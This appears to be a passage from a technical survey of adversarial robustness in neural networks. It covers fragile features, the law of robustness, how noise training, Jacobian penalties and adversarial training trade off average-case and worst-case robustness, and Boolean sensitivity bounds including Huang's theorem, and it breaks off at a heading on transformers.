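Suppose that each of 3,072 coordinates equals 0.1 times the label, which is +1 or −1, plus independent noise of variance 1. A guess based on one coordinate is right only 54% of the time, but a guess based on the sign of their sum is wrong less than once in 50 million tries. An attacker can remove all this evidence by shifting every coordinate by 0.1 against the label, which is only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. If the data also contained one coordinate with a strong signal, a classifier could be robust by relying on it alone, but training for accuracy gives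 no reason to ignore the other 3,072.

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a trained network assigned them a different class, then labeled each image with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the small alterations must have contained information that helps classify real images.

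This is good evidence that fragile features exist and that networks use them, but it doesn't show that they are the only cause of steep directions. Gao and colleagues cite later work in which networks trained on supposedly robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. Random networks are also steep, although they have learned no features. Enlarging images by copying pixels adds no new features, but robustness doesn't improve as much as the greater distance between images would allow. As Montanari and Wu note, the fragile-features account is compatible with near-linearity. Fragile features can explain why training makes a network steep in particular directions, and near-linearity explains why one gradient step is enough to exploit them.

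### Feature compression

Gao and colleagues argue that networks are fragile because their gradients point in the wrong direction. Suppose that two examples of different classes are a distance D apart and that a network's output must change by M between them. If the gradient has a constant length s and makes an angle θ with the line between the examples, then

M = s · D · cos θ.

An attacker who follows the gradient achieves the same change by moving a distance of M/s = D cos θ. If the gradient points along the line between the examples, this distance is D, so the attacker gains nothing. If cos θ is 0.1, the distance is only a tenth of D.

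Gao and colleagues attribute fragility more to the gradient's angle than to its size. But the two are linked in the formula, because a poorly aligned gradient must be 1/cos θ times as steep as an aligned one to produce the same outputs. Their account therefore also explains why the gradient is steep. It applies to the pooled network too, where the weights of the unit for an input's class have a cosine of only 0.04 with that input.

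They call the cause feature compression, meaning that the network uses only a small part of the difference between the classes. In one example, each input is Az, where A is a random d-by-d matrix with Gaussian entries of variance 1 and z is a list of d signs. The label is the last sign. Two inputs that differ only in that sign differ by twice the last column of A, a distance of about 2√d. If a linear network's output depends only on the label, it must not vary with the other d − 1 columns. The output can then vary along only one direction, and the last column's component along that direction is only about 1. An attacker can therefore change the predicted label with a change whose size does not grow with d, although any two inputs of different classes are at least of order √d apart.

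The example contains 2^d inputs, far more than the theorem of Vardi and colleagues allows. A linear network can only have a flat boundary, whereas the nearest-point classifier can bend its boundary around the data. The example therefore partly reflects the limits of linear functions, and may not show how training affects a flexible network.

The experiments suggest that the effect extends to nonlinear networks, although most of them are very small. Gao and colleagues trained 50 linear networks on data with 12 inputs, and 20 of them fitted all the training data. In 18 of these, the weights pointed in nearly the predicted direction. Changing the labels they assigned took, on average, 36% of the perturbation that the nearest-point classifier would require, compared with a predicted 33%. In a ReLU network with 17 inputs, attacks succeeded with about 15% of that perturbation, and the cosine between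 the gradient and the relevant column was also about 0.15.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

A network may also be steep because it has too few parameters to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a lower bound known as the law of robustness. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy training labels more closely than the noise level allows, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

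√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely it fits the noise. The parameters must also have a bounded size, and a small change to them must change the function only slightly. The inputs have a length of about 1, and their distribution must satisfy an isoperimetric condition, under which any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs.

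The bound comes from a counting argument. Under the isoperimetric condition, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by only about L/√d between inputs. The probability that a function chosen in advance fits n noisy labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

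For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. The bound for a network with 10 million parameters is about 3.9, and it falls to 1 at 154 million parameters. These figures are rough, because natural images do not vary freely in all 3,072 dimensions and the bound leaves out constants.

The law can explain why a network must be steep somewhere, but not why networks are steep near most inputs. Bartlett and colleagues point out that a large Lipschitz constant alone does not explain why adversarial examples are so common and easy to find, because that depends on how the function behaves near each input. The bound is also well below the slopes of random networks. A random ReLU network with a slope of 0.7 for inputs of length √d has a slope of about 39 when the inputs are rescaled to length 1, which is ten times the bound for a network with 10 million parameters. Having enough parameters also does not ensure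 that training will find a smooth fit, because the results of Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues hold for networks of any width.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, examine how the law relates to robust generalisation, meaning that a low loss under attack on the training data carries over to new data. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, L the Lipschitz constant and ρ the size of the perturbation. With a squared-error loss, the training loss under attack is at most

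(√(ordinary training loss) + Lρ)²,

while the expected loss under attack on new data is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise. If σ² is 0.25, the ordinary training loss is zero, L is 1 and ρ is 0.1, the loss under attack is at most 0.01 on the training data but at least 0.25 on new data. A smooth function that fits noisy labels can therefore seem robust on its training data and still have a high loss on new data.

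More and colleagues ask whether this gap requires a larger Lipschitz constant than the law already requires. They start from a version of the law for arbitrary bounded data, in which the constant must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d). This growth rate stays the same when they consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, but the bound also depends on ρ and on how small the loss is if they consider only functions with a small loss. The link is so far mainly theoretical, because n^(1/d) barely grows in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 input dimensions, it is only 1.004.

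## How training changes each kind of sensitivity

Training a network on slightly perturbed inputs has nearly the same effect as penalising a norm of its Jacobian J. This is the Frobenius norm F if the perturbations are random and the spectral norm S if they are adversarial.

To see why, suppose that training minimises the squared distance between the output f(x) and a target y, and that the network is linear over the length of the perturbation. Gaussian noise of scale σ changes the output by an amount with mean zero and mean squared length σ²F². The average loss under noise is therefore

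‖f(x) − y‖² + σ²F².

An attacker limited to a Euclidean length r can raise the loss to at most

(‖f(x) − y‖ + rS)²,

which is r²S² if the network fits the target exactly. Noise with the same total length r adds only r²F²/d, where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, that penalty is at least 307 times smaller than the attacker's. Noise would have to be at least 17.5 times as long as the attack to match it, and over that length the network may no longer be close to linear.

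With ten classes, F is at most 3.2 times S, so a large reduction in one norm also reduces the other. Both methods should therefore improve both kinds of robustness, though by different amounts.

### Training on Gaussian noise

Ford and colleagues found this pattern in CIFAR-10 networks. On average, training on noisy images and adversarial training both raised the noise scale that caused a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error found. Training on noisy images raised the noise scale more, while adversarial training raised the distance more.

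If every decision boundary were flat, the distance would be 2.33 times the noise scale, so the two figures would always rise together. The difference must therefore come from how the boundaries curve. One likely reason is that the two methods use training examples at different distances from the original images. The noise had a scale of up to 0.4, which corresponds to a length of about 22, while the adversarial perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, giving them a length of at most 1.7.

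A network can classify noisy training images well but do much worse on noisy test images. One CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of scale up to 0.15 correctly labelled 99.9% of its training images but only 77.5% of test images with the same kind of noise.

Noise training also improves accuracy on some natural corruptions and reduces it on others. The table shows an ImageNet network's accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over five severity levels.

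| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Blur, as if through textured glass | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Changed brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Adversarial training had a similar weakness on CIFAR-10. When contrast was reduced most severely, the adversarially trained network classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 85% for the ordinarily trained one. Fog and low contrast make large, coordinated changes to many pixels, so training on small random or adversarial perturbations prepares a network poorly for them.

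Even the gain under Gaussian noise was fragile. When Ford and colleagues tested noisy images saved as compressed files, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 40.3%, less than four points above the ordinary network's. People can hardly tell the compressed and uncompressed versions apart.

Sutton and colleagues were more negative about noise training as a defence. They retrained their networks for nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, adding fresh noise each time a training image appeared. The noise had little effect on the share of images whose classification an attack could change, and heavy noise reduced accuracy.

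These results are compatible with Ford and colleagues' because the two groups measured different things. Sutton and colleagues count an image as vulnerable if any step of up to 5 along the loss gradient flips its label. In their original networks for these pairs, the average successful step was between 0.4 and 1.4. Noise training could therefore double the distance to the boundary and still leave nearly every image vulnerable. The heaviest noise in their experiment had a length of 32. The error rate under that noise would have to be below one in 10¹⁷ for a flat boundary to be more than 5 away.

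### Penalising the norms directly

Instead of perturbing the inputs, engineers can add a multiple of F² or S² to the training loss. The spectral penalty shrinks only the largest singular value. The Frobenius penalty shrinks that value just as strongly, but it also shrinks every other singular value in proportion to its size. This may make the network less sensitive in directions it needs to tell classes apart.

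Roth and colleagues expected a Frobenius penalty to protect less well against attacks because F is only an upper bound on S. They describe F as the sum of all singular values, which can be as much as ten times S in a ten-class network. In fact, F can be at most 3.2 times S in such a network, so the bound is much tighter than their description implies.

Hoffman and colleagues compared the Frobenius penalty with weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of preventing overfitting. Dropout switches off random units during training. The table shows test accuracy and the average Frobenius norm on test images.

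| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Frobenius penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

Ordinary weight decay alone removes most of the Frobenius norm. On CIFAR-10, dropout gave the best accuracy and the largest norm, so a method can improve accuracy on new images without making a network less sensitive. With the Frobenius penalty, estimating the norm from a single random projection per image gave nearly the same result as computing it exactly, and training took 1.3 to 2 times as long as usual.

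On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the penalty made networks more robust to both white noise and attacks, but robustness improved much less than the norm fell. On CIFAR-10, the norm fell 29-fold, while Hoffman and colleagues say the penalty can typically be made strong enough to double the distance at which attacks succeed before it lowers accuracy much. Much of the fall in the norm probably comes from rescaling the logits, which doesn't move the decision boundary.

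On ImageNet, the penalty helped against attacks but brought no visible improvement under white noise. Calling the Frobenius norm an average-case measure would lead one to expect the opposite. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network already tolerated noise well without the penalty. Alternatively, noise strong enough to cause errors may take the input far outside the region that the Jacobian at the image describes. The ImageNet results are preliminary because they come from a single training run at each penalty strength.

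Hoffman and colleagues also report that their penalty outperformed adversarial training on MNIST, but their version of adversarial training was weak. It used a single gradient step that changed each pixel by at most 1% of its range, while one of the test attacks could change each pixel by up to 12.5%.

Earlier researchers had penalised the spectral norm of each layer's weights, which limits only an upper bound on S. In *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022), Johansson, Engsner and colleagues tested whether penalising S itself works better. They estimated S by running power iteration on the whole network. They recorded which ReLU units were active for an image, held that pattern fixed, and passed a random vector forwards and then backwards through the resulting linear network. One such round estimated S accurately enough for training.

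On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, test accuracy was 96.6% with the exact spectral penalty, 96.4% with the Frobenius penalty, 95.7% with the layer-by-layer penalty, 95.6% with weight decay and 94.4% with no penalty. The methods differed little under white noise. Under attack, the exact spectral penalty did best in some KMNIST tests, but no method was best across all datasets and attacks. This is unsurprising, since F and S are so closely tied when there are only ten classes.

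Johansson and colleagues also questioned whether enlarging the region around an image protects it from attacks. On KMNIST, weight decay produced regions about as large as those from the other methods but gave poor protection. However, they measured each region by sampling random points on spheres of increasing radius until one changed the label. In high dimensions, random points almost always miss the nearest part of the boundary, so this procedure measures tolerance to noise. Their result therefore suggests that weight decay can improve average-case robustness without improving worst-case robustness. It is weaker evidence that distance to the boundary doesn't matter.

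### Adversarial training as a spectral penalty

Adversarial training doesn't compute any norm, but Roth and colleagues proved that under certain conditions it is equivalent to penalising the spectral norm at the training points. In the version they analyse, the attacker tries to maximise the distance between the logits of the original and the perturbed image. If the network is linear over the allowed perturbations, this distance is ‖Jδ‖, where δ is the perturbation. With a Euclidean limit of ε, the attack works as follows:

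1. It starts from a random perturbation δ.
2. A forward pass through the network gives the change in the logits, Jδ.
3. A backward pass multiplies this change by the transpose of J. The result, JᵀJδ, points in the direction in which ‖Jδ‖ rises fastest.
4. The attack takes a very long step in that direction and then shrinks the total perturbation back to length ε. Because the step is so long, the old perturbation has almost no influence on the new one.
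5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 from the new perturbation.

This is power iteration. Each round multiplies the component of δ along each right singular vector by the square of its singular value, so the component with the largest singular value comes to dominate. With singular values of 10 and 1, components that start equal are in the ratio 100 to 1 after one round. With singular values of 10 and 9, the ratio is only about 8 to 1 after ten rounds, but this hardly matters because the two directions are almost equally harmful.

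Once the attack has converged, it has moved the logits by εS, so training the network to keep this movement small adds a penalty proportional to S at each training image. The equivalence also holds in earlier rounds, when both methods use the same imperfect estimate of the steepest direction.

The proof requires three conditions:

- The allowed perturbations all lie within one linear piece of the ReLU network.
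- The attack's step size tends to infinity.
- The attacker's loss is a norm of the change in the logits.

Standard adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly. It uses moderate step sizes, its perturbations can cross many linear pieces, and its attack usually maximises the cross-entropy loss for the true label. That loss determines the direction in which the attack pushes the logits, which need not be the direction in which they can move furthest.

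The theorem also covers attacks that limit the largest change to any coordinate, but the penalty is then a different norm of J, defined by the largest output change under that limit. For output changes measured by Euclidean length, computing this norm exactly is NP-hard. In that case, the theorem shows that the attack and the penalty follow the same steps, but it doesn't guarantee that either finds the worst perturbation.

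Roth and colleagues tested how well the result holds in practice by training CIFAR-10 networks in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, a spectral penalty at the data, and a spectral penalty on each layer's weights. They chose the strength of each penalty so that accuracy on unaltered images matched that of the adversarially trained network. Otherwise, one method could have looked more robust only because it gave up more accuracy.

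Adversarial training and the spectral penalty at the data had very similar effects. Both greatly reduced the singular values at test images, and as attacks grew stronger, networks trained with either method lost accuracy at almost the same rate. Networks trained with mixtures of the two methods performed about the same. The layer-by-layer penalty hardly changed the singular values and made the network only slightly more robust. This penalty limits how steep the network can be anywhere, but the limit is so far above the slopes at the data that it may have little effect there.

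The theorem assumes that the network is linear, and the experiments also tested this assumption. As an image moved in an adversarial direction, the largest singular value of the ordinary network grew quickly, while those of the two robust networks stayed low. Both robust networks remained close to linear up to the perturbation size used in training. Adversarial training therefore helps to satisfy the linearity assumption under which the theorem applies to it.

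Both methods enlarged the regions around test images in which the same ReLU units stay active, but not the regions around random points in the input space. Robust accuracy can therefore rise even if the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space does not fall.

The equivalence may also explain why training against a single gradient step often fails to protect against stronger attacks. A single step corresponds to one round of power iteration, which may leave the perturbation far from the steepest direction. The network then learns to resist a direction that an attacker who takes more steps wouldn't use.

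But adversarial training doesn't always reduce slopes at the original images, as Jakubovitz and Giryes found on MNIST. A network can also resist small perturbations through thresholds, and no single Jacobian describes how the network behaves on both sides of a threshold.

### Robust accuracy today

Researchers most often compare defences on CIFAR-10 with attacks that change no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range. A common test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks so that a network is less likely to appear robust just because one of them failed.

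In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of about 74% on this test by training larger networks on more synthetic images. No network in Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 comparison did better. Ordinary networks can label well over 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but it may be impossible for robust accuracy to get that high. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people's accuracy on attacked images levelled off at about 90%, because some perturbations within the limit changed what the picture seemed to show.

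Making a network more robust to attacks usually lowers its ordinary accuracy. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10, varying the weight given to robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. For both sizes, more weight on robustness raised accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

### One change with opposite effects

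Noise training, Jacobian penalties and adversarial training mostly improve both kinds of robustness, or improve one and leave the other unchanged. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports a change to training that improves one and worsens the other.

They controlled how strongly each internal unit specialises in one class. If a unit's average response is a for the class that activates it most and b for all other classes, its class selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b). This ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They added the average selectivity to the training loss, with a positive weight to make units less specialised or a negative weight to make them more specialised.

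In tests with natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, reducing selectivity improved average-case robustness. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, and accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption. The result was similar for a larger network and for CIFAR-10, where accuracy improved for 14 of 19 types.

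Under attack, the order reversed, and networks with less selective units lost accuracy faster as the attacks grew stronger. Their Jacobians also had larger norms. Training for robustness changed selectivity in turn. Adversarial training made units more selective, while AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, made them less selective.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that when many units share the information about each class, a corruption that disturbs some of them does less damage. But the same units then respond consistently across images, which gives an attacker more ways to change the output. In the less selective networks, perturbations changed the early layers' activity along more independent directions, which is consistent with this explanation.

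Accuracy improved under every type of corruption, including Gaussian noise, even though the larger Jacobian norm probably means that tiny random noise also changed the outputs more. This is consistent with the close link between F and S, because the Jacobian describes very small changes, whereas these corruptions are large. A network can be more sensitive to tiny changes in an image and still be more likely to classify it correctly after a large corruption. Accuracy also depends on the logit margin, which may have grown along with the Jacobian norm.

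The evidence about attacks is limited because the stronger of the two attacks moved each pixel by only 0.0001 per step, so it would have needed more than 600 steps to reach its limit of 16/255. With fewer steps, it mainly tests how steeply the network's output changes close to the image. Leavitt and Morcos checked for masked gradients and concluded that these could not fully explain the apparent robustness of the more selective networks.

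The following table compares the changes to training.

| Change to training | Accuracy under noise or corruption | Robustness to attacks | Jacobian at the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | much higher under noise, lower in fog | slightly better or unchanged | penalises F to first order |
| Frobenius penalty | higher under noise on small images, no visible change on ImageNet | better | F falls sharply |
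| Spectral penalty at the data | about the same as with other penalties | better, and in one test equal to adversarial training | S falls sharply |
| Spectral penalty on each layer | about the same as with other penalties | mixed results | almost no change in one test |
| Adversarial training | higher under noise and blur, lower in fog | much better | S usually falls |
| Less selective units | higher | worse | norm rises |

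### Objectives between the average and the maximum

Training on random noise gives almost no weight to rare harmful perturbations, while adversarial training uses only the most harmful one. Some researchers have proposed measures between these two extremes.

Rice and colleagues (2021) use the q-norm of the loss. If Δ is a random perturbation and ℓ(x + Δ) is the resulting loss, the q-norm is

(average over Δ of ℓ(x + Δ)^q)^(1/q).

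With q = 1, this is the average loss. As q grows, large losses dominate, and in the limit the q-norm equals the maximum.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning*, a chapter of Robey's thesis, uses a quantile instead. The quantile loss at level ρ is the smallest value that the loss exceeds for at most a fraction ρ of random perturbations. With ρ = 0.01, training excludes the worst 1% of perturbations and is meant to reduce the loss on the other 99%.

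In high dimensions, a random step usually changes a linear score much less than the worst-case step of the same length. For a score w·x with 3,072 inputs, the ratio of the two changes is the cosine of the angle between the random step and w. This cosine is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√3,072, or about 1/55.

A Gaussian variable exceeds 4.75 standard deviations about once in a million tries, so the one-in-a-million direction produces 4.75/55.4, or about 9%, of the worst-case change. The average hundredth power of a standard Gaussian variable is 1 × 3 × 5 × … × 99, and the hundredth root of this product is 6.1. The q-norm with q = 100 is therefore about 6.1/55.4, or 11%, of the worst-case change.

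| Measure of the change in a linear score | Share of the worst-case change |
|---|---|
| Average size (q = 1) | 1.4% |
| Root mean square (q = 2) | 1.8% |
| q = 10 | 3.6% |
| q = 100 | 11% |
| q = 1,000 | 32% |
| q = 10,000 | 70% |
| Exceeded by one direction in 100 | 4.2% |
| Exceeded by one direction in a million | 8.6% |
| Exceeded by one direction in 10¹⁵ | 14% |

Fewer than one direction in 10¹⁹⁰ produces even half of the worst-case change. In this example, therefore, no practical choice of ρ gives a value close to the maximum, and q would have to be in the thousands to get that close.

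These figures are for the size of the change in a score, and the same q can give very different results for other losses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the q-norm is the error rate raised to the power 1/q. With q = 100, an error rate of one in a million gives a q-norm of 0.87, close to the value of 1 it would have if every perturbation caused an error.

The average is also hard to estimate when q is large. In the linear example with q = 100, most of it comes from directions about ten standard deviations from the mean, which occur less than once in 10²² tries. An estimate from a million random directions would typically be about 8% of the worst-case change, while the true value is 11%. Rice and colleagues therefore use a sampling method that gradually shifts from typical perturbations towards harmful ones. It gave much better estimates than simple random sampling,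 and they used it to find that networks trained for one value of q were not the best at others.

The quantile has a different problem during training, which is that its gradient depends only on perturbations whose loss is right at the threshold. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* therefore minimises the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. This average is never less than the quantile, so reducing it also limits the quantile. For the linear score with ρ = 0.01, the average corresponds to 4.8% of the worst-case change and the quantile to 4.2%.

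The researchers tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) and found that it balanced average-case and worst-case performance with much less computation than adversarial training. The linear example suggests that, for white noise, the balance should be close to the average case, because a network can meet the quantile objective without resisting perturbations close to the worst case.

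### When an intermediate measure suits the risk

If perturbations come from a source that does not depend on the network, such as electronic noise in a camera, the maximum is too strict a measure. Engineers who use it may sacrifice accuracy to prevent an event that will never happen. The average can be too lenient, because a rare error may be serious. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces about 2.6 million a day, so an error that noise causes once in a million pictures would occur two or three times a day. A quantile at the one-in-a-million level describes this risk well if the noise used in testing resembles the camera's.

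A low probability of harm offers little protection against an attacker who can compute gradients, because they don't draw directions at random. Even a restricted attacker can do better than the quantile suggests. In the linear example, someone who can combine 23 random directions can typically match the one-in-a-million direction, because a random 23-dimensional subspace contains a step with about 8.6% of the worst-case effect. For such an attacker, the appropriate measure is the maximum effect over the perturbations they can produce.

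Quantiles can also describe variation between whole settings. Robey applies them to networks that must work in places missing from their training data, with wildlife camera photographs as one example. A network trained this way should perform well in most new locations, though perhaps badly in a few unusual ones. This is more realistic than requiring it to succeed in every conceivable location, but it assumes that the training locations are typical of those where people will use it.

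The difference between the measures also depends on how many ways the input can vary. If the only possible change is a uniform shift in brightness, and every shift up to some limit is equally likely, random testing has no rare direction to miss. If the score also changes in proportion to the shift, the value exceeded by one shift in 100 is 98% of the maximum, and the q-norm with q = 100 is about 95% of it. Random testing then finds nearly the worst case within a few hundred tries, but it would practically never do so if 3,072 pixel values changed independently.

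## What each measure says about the complexity of the learned function

A function can be nearly flat at most inputs and very steep at a few, so its average-case sensitivity across inputs can be much lower than its worst-case sensitivity. This can happen even in a network with a single output, where the Frobenius and spectral norms of the Jacobian are equal at each input. Whether such a function counts as simple depends on which inputs matter.

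### A bump and a ripple

Suppose a function on a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is zero except inside a ball of radius 0.1, where it rises like a cone to a height of 1. Its slope inside the ball is 10, which is also its maximum slope. But the ball fills only 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the cube, so the mean slope is 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. Halving the radius doubles the maximum slope and divides the mean slope by 512, so the maximum can exceed the mean by any factor.

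The function 0.001x₁ has a slope of 0.001 everywhere. Its maximum slope is 10,000 times lower than the bump's, but its mean slope is almost 400,000 times higher.

A function can have high slopes on both measures and still vary little overall. The function 0.01 sin(1000x) has a maximum slope of 10 and a mean absolute slope of 6.4, but its value stays within 0.01 of zero. Adding it to a logit margin of 1 would never change a label. The straight line 10x has the same maximum slope and a higher mean slope. Over an interval of length 1, the line rises steadily by 10, while the sine function completes about 159 cycles.

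### Slopes and frequencies

The mean squared slope does measure one kind of complexity exactly, which is how much of a function consists of rapid oscillations. Suppose f repeats with period 2π in each of its d inputs. Its Fourier series writes it as a sum of waves,

f(x) = Σ c_k e^(ik·x),

where k is a list of d whole numbers, its length |k| is the wave's frequency, and |c_k|² is the wave's energy. The energies add up to the mean of f². Differentiating multiplies each wave by ik, so

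mean squared slope = Σ |k|² |c_k|².

Dividing this by the total energy gives the average squared frequency, weighted by energy. For a network with several outputs, adding the results for each output gives the mean of F², the squared Frobenius norm.

The wave sizes give only an upper bound on the maximum slope:

maximum slope ≤ Σ |k| |c_k|.

The ripple 0.01 sin(1000x) consists of two waves with frequency 1,000 and coefficients of size 0.005. The identity gives a mean squared slope of 50, or a root mean square of 7.1. The bound gives 10, which is the true maximum slope.

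With more waves, the maximum also depends on how they line up. Each term in the sum

sin x + sin(2x)/2 + sin(3x)/3 + … + sin(100x)/100

has a maximum slope of 1. All 100 terms reach it at x = 0, so the sum has a slope of 100 there, although its root mean square slope is only 7.1. If we shift each wave sideways by a random amount, the energies and the root mean square slope stay the same, but the maximum slope typically drops to about 20. The bump is an extreme case of alignment, because it has very little energy, spread over many frequencies, and its waves reinforce one another in only one place.

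The identity weights every point in the input space equally, so unlike an average of Jacobian norms over images, it also counts oscillations far from the data.

### Flipping bits

When the input is a string of n bits, the smallest change is to flip one bit. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of these flips that change its output. The average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ inputs, and the maximum sensitivity is the largest value at any input. If we code the outputs as +1 and −1 and treat half the change caused by each flip as a slope, the sensitivity is the squared length of the gradient.

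The AND function returns "yes" only if all n bits are 1. At the all-ones input, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the sensitivity is n. At each of the n inputs with exactly one zero, only flipping that zero changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 1. It is zero everywhere else. The sensitivities add up to 2n across 2ⁿ inputs, so the average is n · 2^(1−n). For large n, AND is therefore a discrete version of the bump, with high worst-case sensitivity and low average sensitivity.

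Parity, which indicates whether the number of ones is even, changes when any bit of any input is flipped. Majority, which indicates whether ones outnumber zeros, is sensitive to single flips only when the two counts are close. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) work out its sensitivity at each input in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. If n is odd and the counts differ by one, flipping any of the (n + 1)/2 bits with the more common value changes the result.

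| Function | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Average for n = 21 | Maximum for n = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | n · 2^(1−n) | n | 0.00002 | 21 |
| Majority (n odd) | about √(2n/π) | (n + 1)/2 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Parity | n | n | 21 | 21 |

The Fourier identity has a discrete counterpart, which Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use to connect sensitivity with earlier work on polynomials. If we code the bits as +1 and −1 too, every function is a unique sum of products of distinct bits. Let λ_P be the coefficient of the product of the bits in a set P, and |P| the number of bits in that set. Then

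average sensitivity = Σ |P| λ_P².

For outputs of ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so the average sensitivity is the average number of bits per product, weighted by the squared coefficients. For example, the majority of three bits is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Each squared coefficient is ¼, so the average sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4, or 1.5.

### Maximum sensitivity limits the degree

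A function's degree is the number of bits in the largest product that its polynomial contains. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that

maximum sensitivity ≥ √degree,

which settled a question that had been open for about thirty years. A function with maximum sensitivity s therefore has a degree of at most s². For the majority of three bits, the maximum sensitivity is 2 and the degree is 3, which is within the limit of 4.

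The proof treats the 2ⁿ inputs as corners of a cube, where two corners are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Gotsman and Linial had found this geometric form of the problem in 1992. The proof assumes that f has degree n. (If its degree is lower, we can fix the bits outside one of its largest products, which cannot raise the maximum sensitivity.) We then multiply f by the parity of the input. Because f contains the product of all n bits, it is correlated with parity, so the result takes one of its two values, +1 or −1, at more than half the corners. Let H be the set of those corners. Two neighbours in H have the same result but different parity, so f must differ between them. For any corner in H, each neighbour in H therefore corresponds to a bit flip that changes f.

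The last step is to show that some corner of H has at least √n neighbours in H. Huang took the matrix that has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and changed some of the 1s to −1 so that the matrix's square is n times the identity. Half of its eigenvalues are then √n and half are −√n. Because H contains more than half the corners, a standard theorem shows that deleting the rows and columns outside H leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. Since all the entries are 0, 1 or −1, no eigenvalue can exceed the largest number of nonzero entries in a row, which is the largest number of neighbours that any corner of H has in H. That number is therefore at least √n.

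The bound is the best possible. For example, the function that splits 25 bits into five groups of five and returns "yes" if every group contains at least one 1 has degree 25, but its maximum sensitivity is only 5. When the output is "no", changing one bit can flip it only if exactly one group is all zeros, and then any of that group's five bits works. When the output is "yes", changing a bit flips it only if that bit is the only 1 in its group, so at most one bit per group can do so.

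Huang's theorem, combined with earlier results, implies that a function with low maximum sensitivity is simple at every input. An algorithm can compute the function by reading input bits one at a time, and the number of bits it needs is at most a fixed power of the maximum sensitivity.

No such bound exists for the average. The AND of 21 bits has an average sensitivity of 0.00002, but its degree is 21, and confirming that all the bits are 1 requires reading every one of them. The product of all 21 bits has a coefficient of about one in a million. This makes the degree 21, because any nonzero coefficient counts, but it adds almost nothing to the average, which weights each product by its squared coefficient.

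A low average sensitivity shows that a simple function can approximate f at most inputs. If the average sensitivity is a, the squared coefficients of products of t or more bits add up to at most a/t of the total. In the example with five groups of five, the average sensitivity is about 1.4, so products of 14 or more bits account for less than 10%. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also cites Friedgut's theorem that a function with low average sensitivity can be approximated by one that depends on only a few bits. AND, for example, differs from a constant "no" at only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

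For random noise, the average is the more useful measure. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu et al., 2025) studies noise that keeps each bit with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with a random one. It uses Huang's theorem to prove that the output changes with probability at most ½(1 − ρ^(s²)), where s is the maximum sensitivity. The average sensitivity a gives a tighter bound, ½(1 − ρ^a). This follows from the Fourier form because noise shrinks a product of |P| bits by a factor of ρ^|P|, and the weighted average of these factors is at least ρ^a. For the five-group function with ρ = 0.99, the maximum gives a bound of 11% and the average gives 0.7%.

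### Which functions transformers favour

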